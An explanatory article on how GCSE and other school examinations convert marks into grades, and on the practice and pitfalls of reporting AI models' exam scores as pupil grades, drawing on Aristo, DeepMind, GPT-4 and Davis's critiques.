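# Testing neural models on school examinations and converting their scores into grades

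## How a school examination turns answers into a grade

In a school examination, large numbers of pupils sit the same papers under the same conditions, and an outside body marks and grades them. Researchers in artificial intelligence also give these papers to neural models, which are computer programs that learn from many examples to produce answers. They often report the results as schools do, as a grade, a percentile or a pass. In a well-known early case from 2019, a model built at the AI company DeepMind correctly answered 14 of 40 British maths questions, which its developers called equivalent to the performance of an E grade student.

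No fixed share of right answers earns a pupil an E or any other grade. The DeepMind comparison is based on the GCSE (General Certificate of Secondary Education), which pupils in England take subject by subject, mostly at 16. Four exam boards write and mark the papers: AQA, OCR, Pearson (under the brand name Edexcel) and WJEC (as Eduqas in England). A government regulator, Ofqual, sets the rules they follow.

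### From an answer to a raw mark

One question on an AQA maths paper in June 2025 required pupils to work out 6 × 20 = 120, find 70% of that, which is 84, and add the two to get 204. A pupil who found 120 but took 70% of it to be 74, and so answered 194, would still earn some marks. According to AQA's *GCSE Mathematics Results Snapshot 2025* (2025), almost 90% of candidates earned some marks on this question, most commonly for finding 120 and then adding 70% of it, even if they had miscalculated the 70%.

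Examiners use a mark scheme, the exam board's document listing which answers and steps of working earn which marks. A mark for a valid step is a method mark, and a pupil who earns some but not all of the marks for a question has earned partial credit. Whether a wrong or incomplete answer earns any marks depends on the question. On one of the harder June 2025 papers, the most common answer to one question was 3, from pupils who had missed or misunderstood a square root sign, and that answer earned one mark. On another question, pupils who rearranged the equation of a line but went no further earned nothing, because the question was worth only one mark.

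The raw mark is what the examiner awards before any rescaling. The pupil who wrote 194 takes a mark or two from that question into the total for the paper. In most subjects the board then adds up the totals for the separate papers, though in a few it gives some papers more weight than others. Cambridge OCR's *GCSE (9-1) qualification and notional component raw mark grade boundaries* (2026) states that a single paper has a mark but no grade. A GCSE maths grade is based on three papers, which take four and a half hours in total. A model that has answered one paper, or a selection of questions from several, has done work for which no pupil would receive a grade.

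### Tiers and grade scales

The last step is to compare the total with the grade boundaries. A grade boundary is the lowest mark that earns a given grade on a given paper in a given session. For example, if the boundary for a B is 60, a mark of 60 earns a B and 59 earns a C (Edexcel, *Grade Boundaries*, 2013).

For maths there is a complication, which is that the papers come in two versions. Schools enter each pupil for either the Foundation tier or the Higher tier. The questions differ, though the two tiers share some, and so do the boundaries and the grades on offer. Under the old letter scale, which ran from A* at the top down to G (with U, "unclassified", below it), a Foundation candidate could get no better than a C. These were Edexcel's boundaries for its Mathematics A course in March 2013, out of 200 raw marks on either tier:

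| Grade | Foundation | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| A* | not available | 168 |
| A | not available | 136 |
| B | not available | 99 |
| C | 147 | 63 |
| D | 123 | 31 |
| E | 99 | 15 |
| F | 75 | not available |
| G | 51 | not available |

A total of 99 marks was a B on the Higher papers but an E on the Foundation papers. An E required about half the marks on the Foundation tier and 7.5% on the Higher tier. Anyone converting a model's score into a grade therefore has to know which tier the questions came from, and a mixture of questions from both tiers has no official grade boundaries.

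England has since replaced the letters with numbers, from 9 (the highest) to 1, starting with maths and English in 2017. Ofqual's *GCSE 9 to 1 grades* (2018) explains that the two scales line up at three points: the bottom of grade 7 matches the bottom of the old A, the bottom of 4 matches the bottom of C, and the bottom of 1 matches the bottom of G. Between those points the match is only approximate. Grades 3, 2 and 1 cover the old D, E, F and G, so an old E has no exact equivalent on the new scale.

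The tiers remained after the change. Foundation candidates can now get grades 5 to 1, and Higher candidates can get grades 9 to 4, with a narrow grade 3 for those who just miss a 4. That grade 3 is normally half as wide as the grade 4 above it. For example, if grade 5 started at 70 marks and grade 4 at 50, grade 3 would start at 40, and a Higher candidate with 39 would get a U. According to Ofqual's *GCSE maths grade boundaries* (2017), boards must give half the marks on a Higher paper to questions for grades 7 to 9 and half to questions for grades 4 to 6, which leaves only about a sixth of the marks for pupils working at grade 4. As a result, about 20% of the marks on the Higher tier was enough in the first year for a 4, the grade that many colleges and employers treat as a pass, which surprised many people.

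Who sits the exam also matters, because the average GCSE candidate is not quite the average 16-year-old. Of AQA's maths entries in June 2025, 61.6% were for the Foundation tier, and 43% of those Foundation entries came from people older than 16.

### Why boundaries move, and who moves them

Boards try to write papers of the same difficulty every year but never quite succeed. Ofqual's *A Comparison of Expected Difficulty, Actual Difficulty and Assessment of Problem Solving* (2015) gives one reason, which is that pupils stumble over a problem's setting or particular numbers in ways that expert mathematicians often fail to foresee. The boards therefore set the grade boundaries only after pupils have sat the papers and examiners have nearly finished marking. They set them lower if a paper turned out to be hard and higher if it turned out to be easy.

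Exam boards start from a statistical prediction. Under Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England*, a board takes the schools it can match to earlier data, looks at the grades their 16-year-olds got in 2024, and uses these to predict what share of this year's 16-year-olds should reach each key grade. (When grades were letters, the prediction was based on pupils' own test results at age 11.) The board then looks for the marks that would produce those shares. If 20% of candidates were predicted to reach grade 7, it would look for the mark that 20% of them had scored at or above. That mark might be 110 on a hard paper and 125 on an easier one.

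Senior examiners then read scripts on and around the suggested boundary and compare them with scripts from the same boundary a year earlier, as Ofqual's *GCSE and A level grading* describes. They recommend the final boundary mark using both the scripts and the statistical prediction. They have some freedom to depart from the prediction, but not much. In a subject with more than 3,000 matched 16-year-olds, a board whose results at grade 7 or grade 4 differ from the prediction by more than one percentage point must generally give Ofqual a full technical explanation. In tiered subjects, boards must also check that a grade 4 or 5 means the same on both tiers, usually by linking the two sets of papers statistically.

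If the boards keep grades close to a prediction based on earlier results, a real improvement in what pupils know would raise the grade boundaries rather than the grades. To detect such changes, Ofqual uses the National Reference Test, a short test in English and maths that a sample of pupils takes a few months before the examinations. Its questions stay much the same from year to year, so the results can show a change that GCSE grades would hide.

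In August 2026, because of the test results, Ofqual required the exam boards to set lower maths boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have. *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (Ofqual, 2026) reports that 23.9% of pupils were working at grade 7 or above in maths, up from 19.9% in 2017, and Ofqual judged the rise to be genuine. The share at grade 4 or above rose from 70.7% to 71.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. In English, the share at grade 4 or above fell from 69.9% to 66.1%, but Ofqual saw no sustained trend and left the boundaries alone.

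### Fixed by a standard or fixed by rank

There are two basic ways to set grades. One fixes a standard in advance and passes everyone who meets it, as a driving test does. The other fixes the share of candidates who get each grade, so the best tenth, for example, get the top grade however well or badly the whole group did. A percentile is a result of the second kind because it gives only the share of a named group who scored at or below a given mark.

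Ofqual places the GCSE with the first kind, saying there are no quotas and no cap on the number of pupils who can get any grade. That is formally right, but the boards start from predicted shares and must justify any departure from them. The history of maths grading suggests that these predictions have a strong influence. Results on the reference test at grade 7 were significantly above 2017 in 2019, 2024 and 2025, but Ofqual did not adjust the boundaries in any of those years. In 2019 it attributed the rise to schools getting used to a new examination, and in the two later years it wanted firmer evidence of a trend. Ofqual also once planned to use rank explicitly. Its *New GCSE Grading Structure* (2015) announced that the top 20% of those at grade 7 or above would get a 9, but the present rule for the 9 boundary aims at a predicted share instead.

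The GCSE is probably best described as a standard that the exam boards locate with the help of pupils' rank order. This makes it awkward to convert a model's score into a grade, because the grade boundary on each paper reflects how hard that paper was for the pupils who sat it. The same paper may have been harder or easier for the model.

### Uniform marks

Grade boundaries that move between sessions cause a problem when pupils take a course in separate units. Until the recent reforms many GCSEs were modular, so classmates might sit the same unit in different sessions, with papers of different difficulty. Adding up their raw marks would have been unfair. The exam boards therefore converted raw marks to uniform marks, a scale on which each grade starts at the same point in every session.

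Edexcel's document for March 2013 prints both scales side by side. On the last Higher unit of its modular course, Mathematics B, the paper carried 80 raw marks, which became 160 uniform marks. An A started at 57 raw marks and a B at 45. On the uniform scale an A always started at 128 (80% of 160) and a B at 112 (70%). The table gives only the boundaries, and the usual way to fill in the marks between them is a straight line. A pupil with 51 raw marks was halfway from B to A:

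uniform mark = 112 + (51 − 45) / (57 − 45) × (128 − 112) = 112 + 0.5 × 16 = 120

If the paper had been harder, with the B boundary at 40 raw marks and the A boundary at 52, a candidate would have needed only 46 raw marks for the same 120 uniform marks. Uniform marks also put the two tiers on a common scale. A C on this unit was worth 96 uniform marks on either tier, though it took 34 raw marks out of 80 on Higher and 66 out of 80 on Foundation.

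Most GCSEs in England are now linear, meaning that pupils take all the papers at the end of the course. Linear courses don't need uniform marks, but courses that are still split into units use them. In old documents, "70%" may mean 70% of the uniform marks, which a pupil reached on the paper above with 56% of the raw marks.

### How reliable the human grade is

A pupil's grade is a somewhat imprecise standard for comparing a model with a pupil. *Marking consistency metrics*, an Ofqual study of the summer 2017 examinations by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, provides the best evidence of how imprecise it is.

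The study rests on a routine check. Senior examiners choose some real answers, agree a "definitive" mark for each, and the board slips these answers unannounced into the work of ordinary examiners. That yielded some 16 million comparisons between an examiner's mark and the definitive one. For each question the researchers worked out the average difference and its spread, and then added these up over all the questions in a qualification. The averages simply add. The spreads add as squares, on the assumption that errors on different questions are independent:

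σ(total) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

That figure can be used to estimate how likely a script is to get its definitive grade. Suppose a grade is 20 marks wide and σ is 4. A script in the middle of the grade is 10 marks, or 2.5σ, from either edge, so it has a 99% chance of getting its definitive grade, while a script exactly on the boundary has about a 50% chance. Averaging this probability over all the candidates gives one number for the qualification, which is higher when grades are wide and when questions have one right answer.

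The chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for maths down to 0.52 for a qualification in English language and literature. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That's the good news…* (2019), from a higher education think tank, gives values in between, taken from Ofqual's chart, of about 85% for biology, 74% for economics, 66% for religious studies and 56% for history. These figures combine GCSEs with AS and A levels, the examinations for older pupils. They are estimates built up from single answers, because no senior examiner re-marked whole sets of papers. In every qualification, the chance of getting the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 95%.

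People disagree about what to call the remainder. In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Dennis Sherwood, a consultant who has campaigned on the subject, weighted the subjects by their numbers of candidates and concluded that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. In *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019), Ofqual objects to the word "wrong". If some examiners give an essay 7 marks and others 8, both marks may be legitimate, and the definitive mark is then only one defensible judgement among several. Sherwood's explanation is similar, as he too blames the imprecision of marks more than careless examiners. The distinction is little comfort to a pupil on the wrong side of a boundary, and it hardly matters for a comparison with a model, because either way a history grade from one set of examiners could easily have been the next grade up or down.

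Official corrections look much rarer. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that schools challenged 4.3% of GCSE grades in summer 2025 and that 1.0% of all grades changed as a result. This 1% does not measure the error rate, because nobody re-examined the unchallenged grades and a review changes a mark only if it was mistaken, not because another examiner would have preferred a different one.

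Marking is also only one source of chance. The same pupil might do better on another day or on a paper with different topics, and the 0.96 for maths does not account for that. Still, disagreement among examiners affects comparisons least in maths. For essays, a claim that a model scored one grade above or below a pupil needs support from more than one marker.

### How researchers usually score a model

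Researchers who test models rarely employ examiners. They usually use exact-match scoring, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a key and gives one point if they match and none otherwise. This method is cheap, quick and more consistent than history marking, since two people who run it get the same result.

Exact match measures something different from an examiner's marks. The pupil who wrote 194 instead of 204 earned part of the marks from the examiner but would earn none from the program. An examiner can also accept any answer within a stated range, or a correct answer that appears in the working, while a strict program may reject a correct answer because of its form. Exact match also usually counts every question equally. Suppose a paper has ten questions worth one mark each and ten worth four, for a total of 50 marks. A model that gets all the short questions right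 but earns no marks on the long ones scores 50% by exact match and 20% in raw marks. If it gets all the long questions right and all the short ones wrong, it still scores 50% by exact match, but 80% in raw marks.

Grade boundaries are in raw marks, so comparing an exact-match percentage with them treats two different quantities as the same. The resulting grade can be too high or too low.

When researchers call a model equivalent to an E grade student, they mean the examination grade its score converts to. This is different from a "grade equivalent" in American school testing, which refers to a school year. A pupil with a grade equivalent of 6.3 has scored what a typical pupil scores in the third month of sixth grade. An E at GCSE is a weak result for a 16-year-old and doesn't mean that the model's answers resemble a younger child's work.

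## The case for examinations as an outside measure

Researchers put up with this awkward conversion because many of them think school examinations can reveal something about a machine that tests they write themselves cannot. *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016) presents this view most fully. Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni both worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, where Etzioni was chief executive and Clark managed Aristo, a program that answered school science questions.

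They were looking for a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for a human. They argued that standardized tests "should be part of any comprehensive measure of AI progress", but not the whole measure, because a written exam leaves out speech, conversation and physical tasks.

### What a good test needs

Clark and Etzioni proposed that an intelligent machine should at least be able to answer a wide variety of questions, including complex ones, show common sense and knowledge of the world, and acquire new knowledge on a large scale. They also set practical requirements for a test, which should give a clear measurement, contain questions at many levels of difficulty, be hard to pass with tricks, be ambitious but realistic, and make people want to work on it.

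They thought school science was suitable. Some questions in New York's fourth-grade test, for pupils aged 9 and 10, only require looking up a fact, such as which part of a plant produces seeds. Another question asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race. Programs that rely on which words often appear together do badly on this question, because "sand" often appears near "surface" and "grass" near "race". To answer reliably, a program has to know that skating works best on a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth.

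Maths questions contain similar traps. If a team won 5 games and lost 3, it played 5 + 3 games. If John had 8 balloons and lost 2, he has 8 − 2 left. The word "lost" goes with addition in the first case and subtraction in the second, so a program has to understand the situation to know which to use.

This mixture meant that a simple program could answer some questions, while the hardest still required real advances. It also made a single trick unlikely to work on every question. Clark and Etzioni contrasted examinations with the Winograd schema challenge, in which a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences of a fixed pattern. They feared that such a uniform format would lead to specialised methods of little general use. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had objected that examinations skip whatever people find obvious. Clark and Etzioni replied that many questions require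 such knowledge without testing it directly.

They cited a public competition to answer eighth-grade science questions as evidence that examinations motivate people. The institute launched it in October 2015, more than 700 teams took part, and scores rose from 32.5% to 58.8% by the end of January.

They concluded that a computer that passed such tests would "not necessarily" be intelligent, but would have several of the skills that people associate with intelligence. At the time, no system came close to passing a full fourth-grade science exam.

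### The reasons and their conditions

Clark and Etzioni's article and later work contain several separate reasons for using examinations, and each holds only under certain conditions.

One advantage of school examinations is that the developer did not write them. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019), a later report on Aristo, points out that many successes in language processing had come on benchmarks built by researchers in the same field. Someone who writes questions for a program may unintentionally favour the kind it can answer, whereas an exam board has no stake in the program's score. This protection is lost if the developer rewords the questions or picks the convenient ones. Clark and Etzioni therefore required programs to take the questions exactly as written. Researchers on Japan's Todai Robot Project, which attempted university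 entrance papers, sometimes modified or annotated the questions first.

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind the E grade comparison, started from a national school curriculum and generated two million training questions for each type of problem in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019). This gave them control over difficulty and let them study each type separately. But they thought it implausible that a model trained on these questions would do well on real examinations, where the wording varies much more. A real examination could therefore test a model on more varied wording than their own questions did.

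Another reason is that examinations come with the marks of thousands of people, so researchers don't have to recruit anyone for a human comparison. For the comparison to be fair, the model must answer the same questions as the candidates and be marked the same way. Boards usually publish results for whole papers, so a model's score on a selection of questions can't be compared with human results unless results for single questions are also available. Such results exist for South Korea's university entrance examination, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). NAVER Cloud's *KoNET* (2025), which describes a set of test questions drawn from Korean school examinations, uses question-by-question error rates from 500,000 candidates.

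Examinations also offer breadth, because each paper samples the many topics in a school syllabus. Examiners assume that a pupil who can answer questions on the sampled topics can probably handle much of the rest. The same inference holds for a model only if researchers keep the full range of questions and if skills that occur together in pupils also occur together in the model. The second condition is much harder to check.

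School examinations are also familiar to the public, since most people have sat them, while few have heard of the tests that AI researchers devise. MIT Technology Review (2015), for example, introduced Aristo to general readers with a question about the season when a rabbit's fur is thickest. Aristo had found in a fourth-grade study guide that bears grow thicker coats in winter, and it had information that rabbits are mammals too. A grade is just as easy to understand, but it informs people only if it means what they think it means. Someone who hears that a program got an A in science will think of a pupil who sat the whole paper, and is unlikely to ask which questions the researchers left out.

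Finally, examination boards write a new paper every year, which saves researchers the time and money needed to replace a test themselves. A fixed test loses value as its questions and answers spread across the web and into training data. A new paper helps only if the developers collected the model's training data before the paper was published and the model cannot search the web during the test. The problems must also be new in substance, but some will closely resemble old ones because boards keep to the same syllabus from year to year.

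### Aristo and the New York science exams

The Allen Institute launched Project Aristo in 2014. The first version scored well below 50% even on fourth-grade multiple-choice questions. The project's main test was the New York Regents science exams, which the state sets at the end of elementary, middle and high school (grades 4, 8 and 12).

The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Clark and colleagues give the approximate make-up of the papers:

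| Share of questions | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no diagram (kept) | 45% | 25% | 40% |
| Multiple choice, with diagram | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Written answer, no diagram | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Written answer, with diagram | 25% | 45% | 20% |

Their best-known result, for grade 8, therefore covers about a quarter of the questions. They left out diagrams because their subject was language and reasoning. Questions that need written answers often call for explanation, and in grade 8 all but 38 of the 482 such questions set over 13 years also involve a diagram.

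Aristo was a combination of eight programs, or solvers, each of which tried to answer the question on its own. The simplest joined the question to each answer option in turn, searched a large collection of text, and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. Another measured how strongly phrases in the question and the option are associated:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the two phrases occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. The value is above zero when the phrases occur together more often than they would by chance. Other solvers linked simple facts into a chain that supported an answer option, or specialised in questions about how an increase in one thing affects another.

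The two strongest solvers used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Facebook had trained on large amounts of text. The Aristo team trained them further on reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions. For each option, the solver gave the model the question, that option and some retrieved sentences to score, then chose the option with the highest score. By 2019 these two solvers accounted for most of Aristo's performance.

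In 2016 Clark and Etzioni reported average scores of 75% for grade 4, 63% for grade 8 and 41% for grade 12 on questions new to the system. Three years later Aristo scored 91.6% for grade 8 and over 83% for grade 12. It got 109 of the 119 grade 8 questions right, and with so few questions, chance alone could move the score by about 5 percentage points either way.

The team took more precautions than most. They never split an examination paper between the training and test questions, and they ran the same system on every grade without adjusting it. They also tested Aristo on the papers from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began and were not in its datasets. It averaged 92.8% for grade 4 and 93.3% for grade 8, so it is unlikely that they had merely tuned it to the older papers.

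The researchers also tested whether Aristo was relying on shortcuts. A version of the RoBERTa solver given only the answer options got 38% right across all the test sets, compared with 25% for guessing. The options therefore contained some clues, but far too few to explain the full score. When the researchers added four more wrong options to each question, chosen to fool Aristo, its scores fell by about 10%.

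Aristo made some odd mistakes. It found several sentences giving the Moon's orbit around the Earth as about 27.3 days, but chose 365 days over 30. On a separate set of simple counting questions, such as how many objects someone is holding after picking up two and dropping one, it scored 6%, well below what guessing would score. Clark and colleagues did not claim that Aristo answered questions as a person would.

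The phrase "from F to A" is less precise than the rest of the work. The F refers to 59.3%, the best score by any system on an eighth-grade science exam in 2016, and the A to Aristo's score of over 90%. Clark and colleagues never define the letters, but they fit the usual American classroom scale, on which 90% or more is an A and anything under 60% is an F. The 59.3% came from another system. Aristo scored 63% that year, which would have been a D. Since 63% is higher than the supposed best score, the two figures probably come from different sets of questions.

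New York's official standards for this exam combine the exam score with laboratory work, weighted about 60 to 40. A total of 65% meets the standard, and over 85% meets it with distinction. Clark and colleagues say that Aristo would reach distinction if the same thresholds applied to their selection of questions, a comparison they call "somewhat loose". It is very loose, because a candidate with full marks on the written exam and none for laboratory work would get about 60% and fall short of the standard. If every written question carried equal marks, the questions Aristo answered correctly would be worth about 14% of the total.

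The A in the title fairly describes a score on one kind of question, but it is not a grade that New York would award. The rise in Aristo's scores on the same kind of question over three years is a stronger result, and it doesn't depend on converting scores into grades.

### How laboratories quote examination results

OpenAI published a table of examination results with GPT-4 in 2023, and other companies have since used examinations to introduce their models, often choosing the best-known one in their own country. The first result in LG AI Research's *EXAONE Deep Released*, from March 2025, is a score of 94.5 in the maths section of South Korea's CSAT. The Korea Times (2025) reported the company's statement that the model had achieved the top grade in all elective subjects. Questions in the maths section carry whole marks, so 94.5 is presumably an average over several attempts or several versions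 of the test.

In December 2025 NAVER, another Korean company, announced that its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think had reached Grade 1, the top grade, in Korean, maths, English and Korean history. NAVER stressed that the model had worked from images of the questions, whereas many models need someone to convert the questions into text first.

NAVER Cloud had already given two reasons for using such papers: people want to know whether models can solve problems as humans do, and tests in English can hide differences that appear in Korean. On its Korean questions, models built for Korean often beat foreign models of similar size. The language difference is a sensible reason to use a national examination, but it also suits NAVER Cloud, which develops a Korean model.

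The Chinese company ByteDance used the gaokao, China's university entrance examination, to see whether its model could generalise, meaning cope with problems it had not met in training. According to the company's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025), the gaokao suits this purpose because it has new questions, covers both humanities and sciences, and tests the understanding of text and images.

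ByteDance also came fairly close to real marking. Two experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them, and reviewers then checked the marks. Seed1.6-Thinking scored 683 out of 750 with humanities subjects and 648 with sciences, both above the past admission thresholds of most universities in Project 985, a group of leading Chinese institutions. But ByteDance assumed full marks for every model in the English listening test, and it took the exam papers from the internet, some with blurry diagrams. A second attempt at biology and chemistry with sharper images raised the science total by 28 marks, to 676.

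The same announcement compares models with candidates for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Their entrance examination, JEE Advanced, is open only to the 250,000 best performers in an earlier round. The top candidate scored 332 out of 360 and the tenth scored 317. ByteDance placed its own model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro within the top ten, and Outlook Business gives Gemini's score as 336.2. ByteDance put each question to the models five times and, like the real examination, deducted marks for wrong answers, which gives a much better basis for a rank than a plain percentage of right answers.

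Indian developers have used the earlier round, JEE Main. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the larger model answered 70 of 75 questions correctly at the first attempt on a paper from 28 January 2026. The company gives June 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so the paper was new to it. With two attempts at each question, the model got all 75 right, but pupils are allowed only one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro first described the diagrams in words for the 12 questions that had them, so the results on those questions depend partly on Gemini.

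None of these companies wrote the questions, but each chose which examination to report, how many attempts to allow and what help to give. An exam board's independence doesn't protect against those choices. Outsiders can run their own tests, as a reporter did with the latest CSAT in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and maths questions correctly. The free version of Perplexity got 71 and free ChatGPT got 60, though the settings and tools differed. The questions could still separate some products, but a model with full marks cannot score any higher, however much it improves. For the strongest models, these sections of the exam no longer have the range of difficulty that Clark and Etzioni wanted from a test.

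## The case against reading a model's grade as a pupil's grade

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that even a perfect score on a school examination would show that a machine understands the subject. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014) argues against the Allen Institute's plan to tackle the New York science tests. AI Magazine printed another of his articles in 2016, directly after Clark and Etzioni's.

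### What examiners leave out

Examinations have to separate candidates, so examiners rarely set questions that every pupil can answer. Such a question adds the same marks to every total and does not help distinguish a B from a C. Examiners lose little by leaving these questions out, because a pupil who has mastered the hard parts of a subject almost certainly knows the obvious parts as well.

Davis objects that this inference works only for people. Tasks that are hard for pupils, such as remembering a technical term or putting numbers into a formula, are often easy for computers, which may also lack knowledge that pupils have without studying it. A program could therefore earn a good mark without the common knowledge that any pupil with that mark has.

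Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, gave examples of such questions. In one, a jar with a tightly closed lid stands on a table. A few peanuts are in the jar in the first version and on the table in the second. Joe shakes the jar and puts it back. Where are the peanuts now? They are in the jar in the first version and on the table in the second, because peanuts can't pass through a closed lid. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a program that relies on which words usually occur together would probably answer both the same way and get one wrong. A ten-year-old would get both right, so the questions would be useless in a school examination.

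For older pupils he used a common chemistry experiment, in which a heated powder gives off oxygen that bubbles into an upside-down beaker of water. He asked what would change if the apparatus were steel instead of glass. The reaction would be the same, but nobody could see the water level to measure the gas.

Clark and Etzioni answered that many examination questions require such knowledge indirectly. Davis had checked this on a sample physics paper for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Eight of its 75 questions drew on knowledge of the everyday world, mostly in minor ways. One needed far more of it than the rest. It described a passenger on a plane with the window shades down, who hangs a ring from a chain and sees it point straight at the floor. Candidates had to work out whether the plane could be standing still, flying steadily, speeding up or slowing down, which requires knowing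 how a cabin floor lies in relation to the wings.

Nearly every question on New York's fourth-grade science test draws on everyday life, but Davis found other faults in the test. A 2014 question gave the noon temperatures on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asked for the temperature on the fifth. The expected answer was 54. A program can get the mark by continuing the number pattern, even though knowing how weather behaves would be a reason to reject the question.

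Davis also rejected the idea of a mental age for machines, because a program's strengths and weaknesses do not match those of any human being. He cited a 2013 paper titled *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. The press reported that AI was now as clever as a young child, although the program could not make up a story or follow a direction. The researchers later changed the title.

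### How models now do on obvious questions

The weakness Davis described has shrunk a great deal. In 2015 he knew of no program that could determine whether you can fold a watermelon. Five years later he and the psychologist Gary Marcus tried about 80 short prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3, almost all at two settings, and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses (Davis and Marcus, 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*).

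A more recent test, SimpleBench, covers space, time, social situations and trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and the people who tried it averaged 83.7%. On SimpleBench's own ranking, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in late 2025 with 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the human average.

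In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave o1-preview 105 problems that he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written, and it answered 90 correctly. A year earlier, GPT-4 with a tool for running code had got 53 completely right. Many of o1-preview's errors were spatial. When a question placed an astronaut on the far side of the Moon during an eclipse, it gave the same answer as for the near side, even though the Moon itself would block the view of the Earth. Davis, though a critic of human scales, judged its performance on these problems comparable to that of a strong maths or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator.

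Researchers can still write easy questions that models get wrong. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) gave eight models 100 such questions, including whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered correctly 80.3% of the time, and all eight models got the same three questions wrong on every attempt. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models with public weights preferred walking over driving to get to a car wash 100 metres away, although the car has to be there. Hiding the distance moved all seven towards driving.

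Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for the cause. Their 1,145 questions each contain an impossible plan surrounded by numbers that prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8% of cases. The researchers had kept the questions that made a strong model fail, so this result does not show how often models fail in general. They also asked about the same facts without the misleading task. This was more informative, because it showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge.

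So the missing knowledge that worried Davis in 2014 is now less of a problem than knowledge a model has but doesn't always use. His point about examinations is unaffected, since it concerns what the questions cover. Two models with identical GCSE marks could differ widely on the car wash, and their grades would not show it.

### What a score assumes about the candidate

Specialists in educational measurement make a more general version of this objection. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, by the British assessment company No More Marking, starts from the principle that a score has no meaning beyond the conclusions people can draw from it. A pupil who saw the exam paper the night before may get the same mark as an honest candidate, but examiners disqualify her because nobody can infer from her mark what she knows.

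Specialists call this validity. The American psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that the different kinds of evidence about a test all bear on whether a score means what people take it to mean. This evidence includes how well the questions cover the subject and how well the scores predict later performance. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) credits the measurement specialist Michael Kane with extending this view. Kane's method is to write down every step from the candidate's answers to the final claim, state what each step assumes, and look for evidence. More ambitious claims need more steps and therefore more evidence.

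Reading a model's GCSE maths grade as a pupil's grade involves converting its answers into a raw mark and the mark into a grade, then inferring from the grade that the model knows the syllabus, and from that knowledge that it has the abilities of pupils with the same grade.

The raw mark is the easiest to defend, as long as the model answers all the papers and examiners apply the mark scheme to its working.

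Researchers need some evidence that the official grade boundaries suit a model before they convert its mark into a grade. Suppose a grade 7 starts at 125 marks on an easy set of papers and at 110 on a hard set. A borderline pupil scores 125 on the easy set and 110 on the hard one, and gets the same grade on both. A model that finds the two sets equally hard might score 118 on both, which would give it a 6 on the easy set and a 7 on the hard one without any change in its ability. Researchers can test for this by giving the model papers from several sessions and checking whether its grade stays the same.

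Claiming that a model knows the syllabus means generalising from the questions it answered to all those the examiners could have set. This is usually safe for pupils. To do the same for a model, researchers would need results for each topic, on reworded questions and on papers absent from its training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term content validity for the requirement that a test's tasks represent every important aspect of what it measures. Davis's objection applies here too, because an examination that leaves out the obvious can meet this requirement for pupils but not for a model.

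The last step, inferring that a model can do what pupils with the same grade can do, needs the most evidence and usually has the least. An employer who asks for a grade 4 in maths relies on long experience of people with that grade. Nearly all of them can also ask for help when they are stuck, or notice an implausible price, such as £4,000 for a sandwich, although the exam didn't test these abilities. With a model, someone has to test for these abilities or test the model on the work itself. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* describes a check of this kind, which compares exam-style medical questions with real patients' records and doctors' decisions to find out whether success on the questions carries over to practice.

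### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Critics of GPT-4 focused on the difference between taking examinations and doing a job. In 2023 OpenAI highlighted the model's examination results, including a reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, responded with *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

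They suspected contamination, but thought a deeper problem would remain without it. A model's vast training text contains questions close to almost any that the examiners might set, so the model can answer with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. Bar exam questions also resemble one another far more than they resemble a lawyer's daily tasks. Success on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to legal work, even though it is a good guide to success on the next set.

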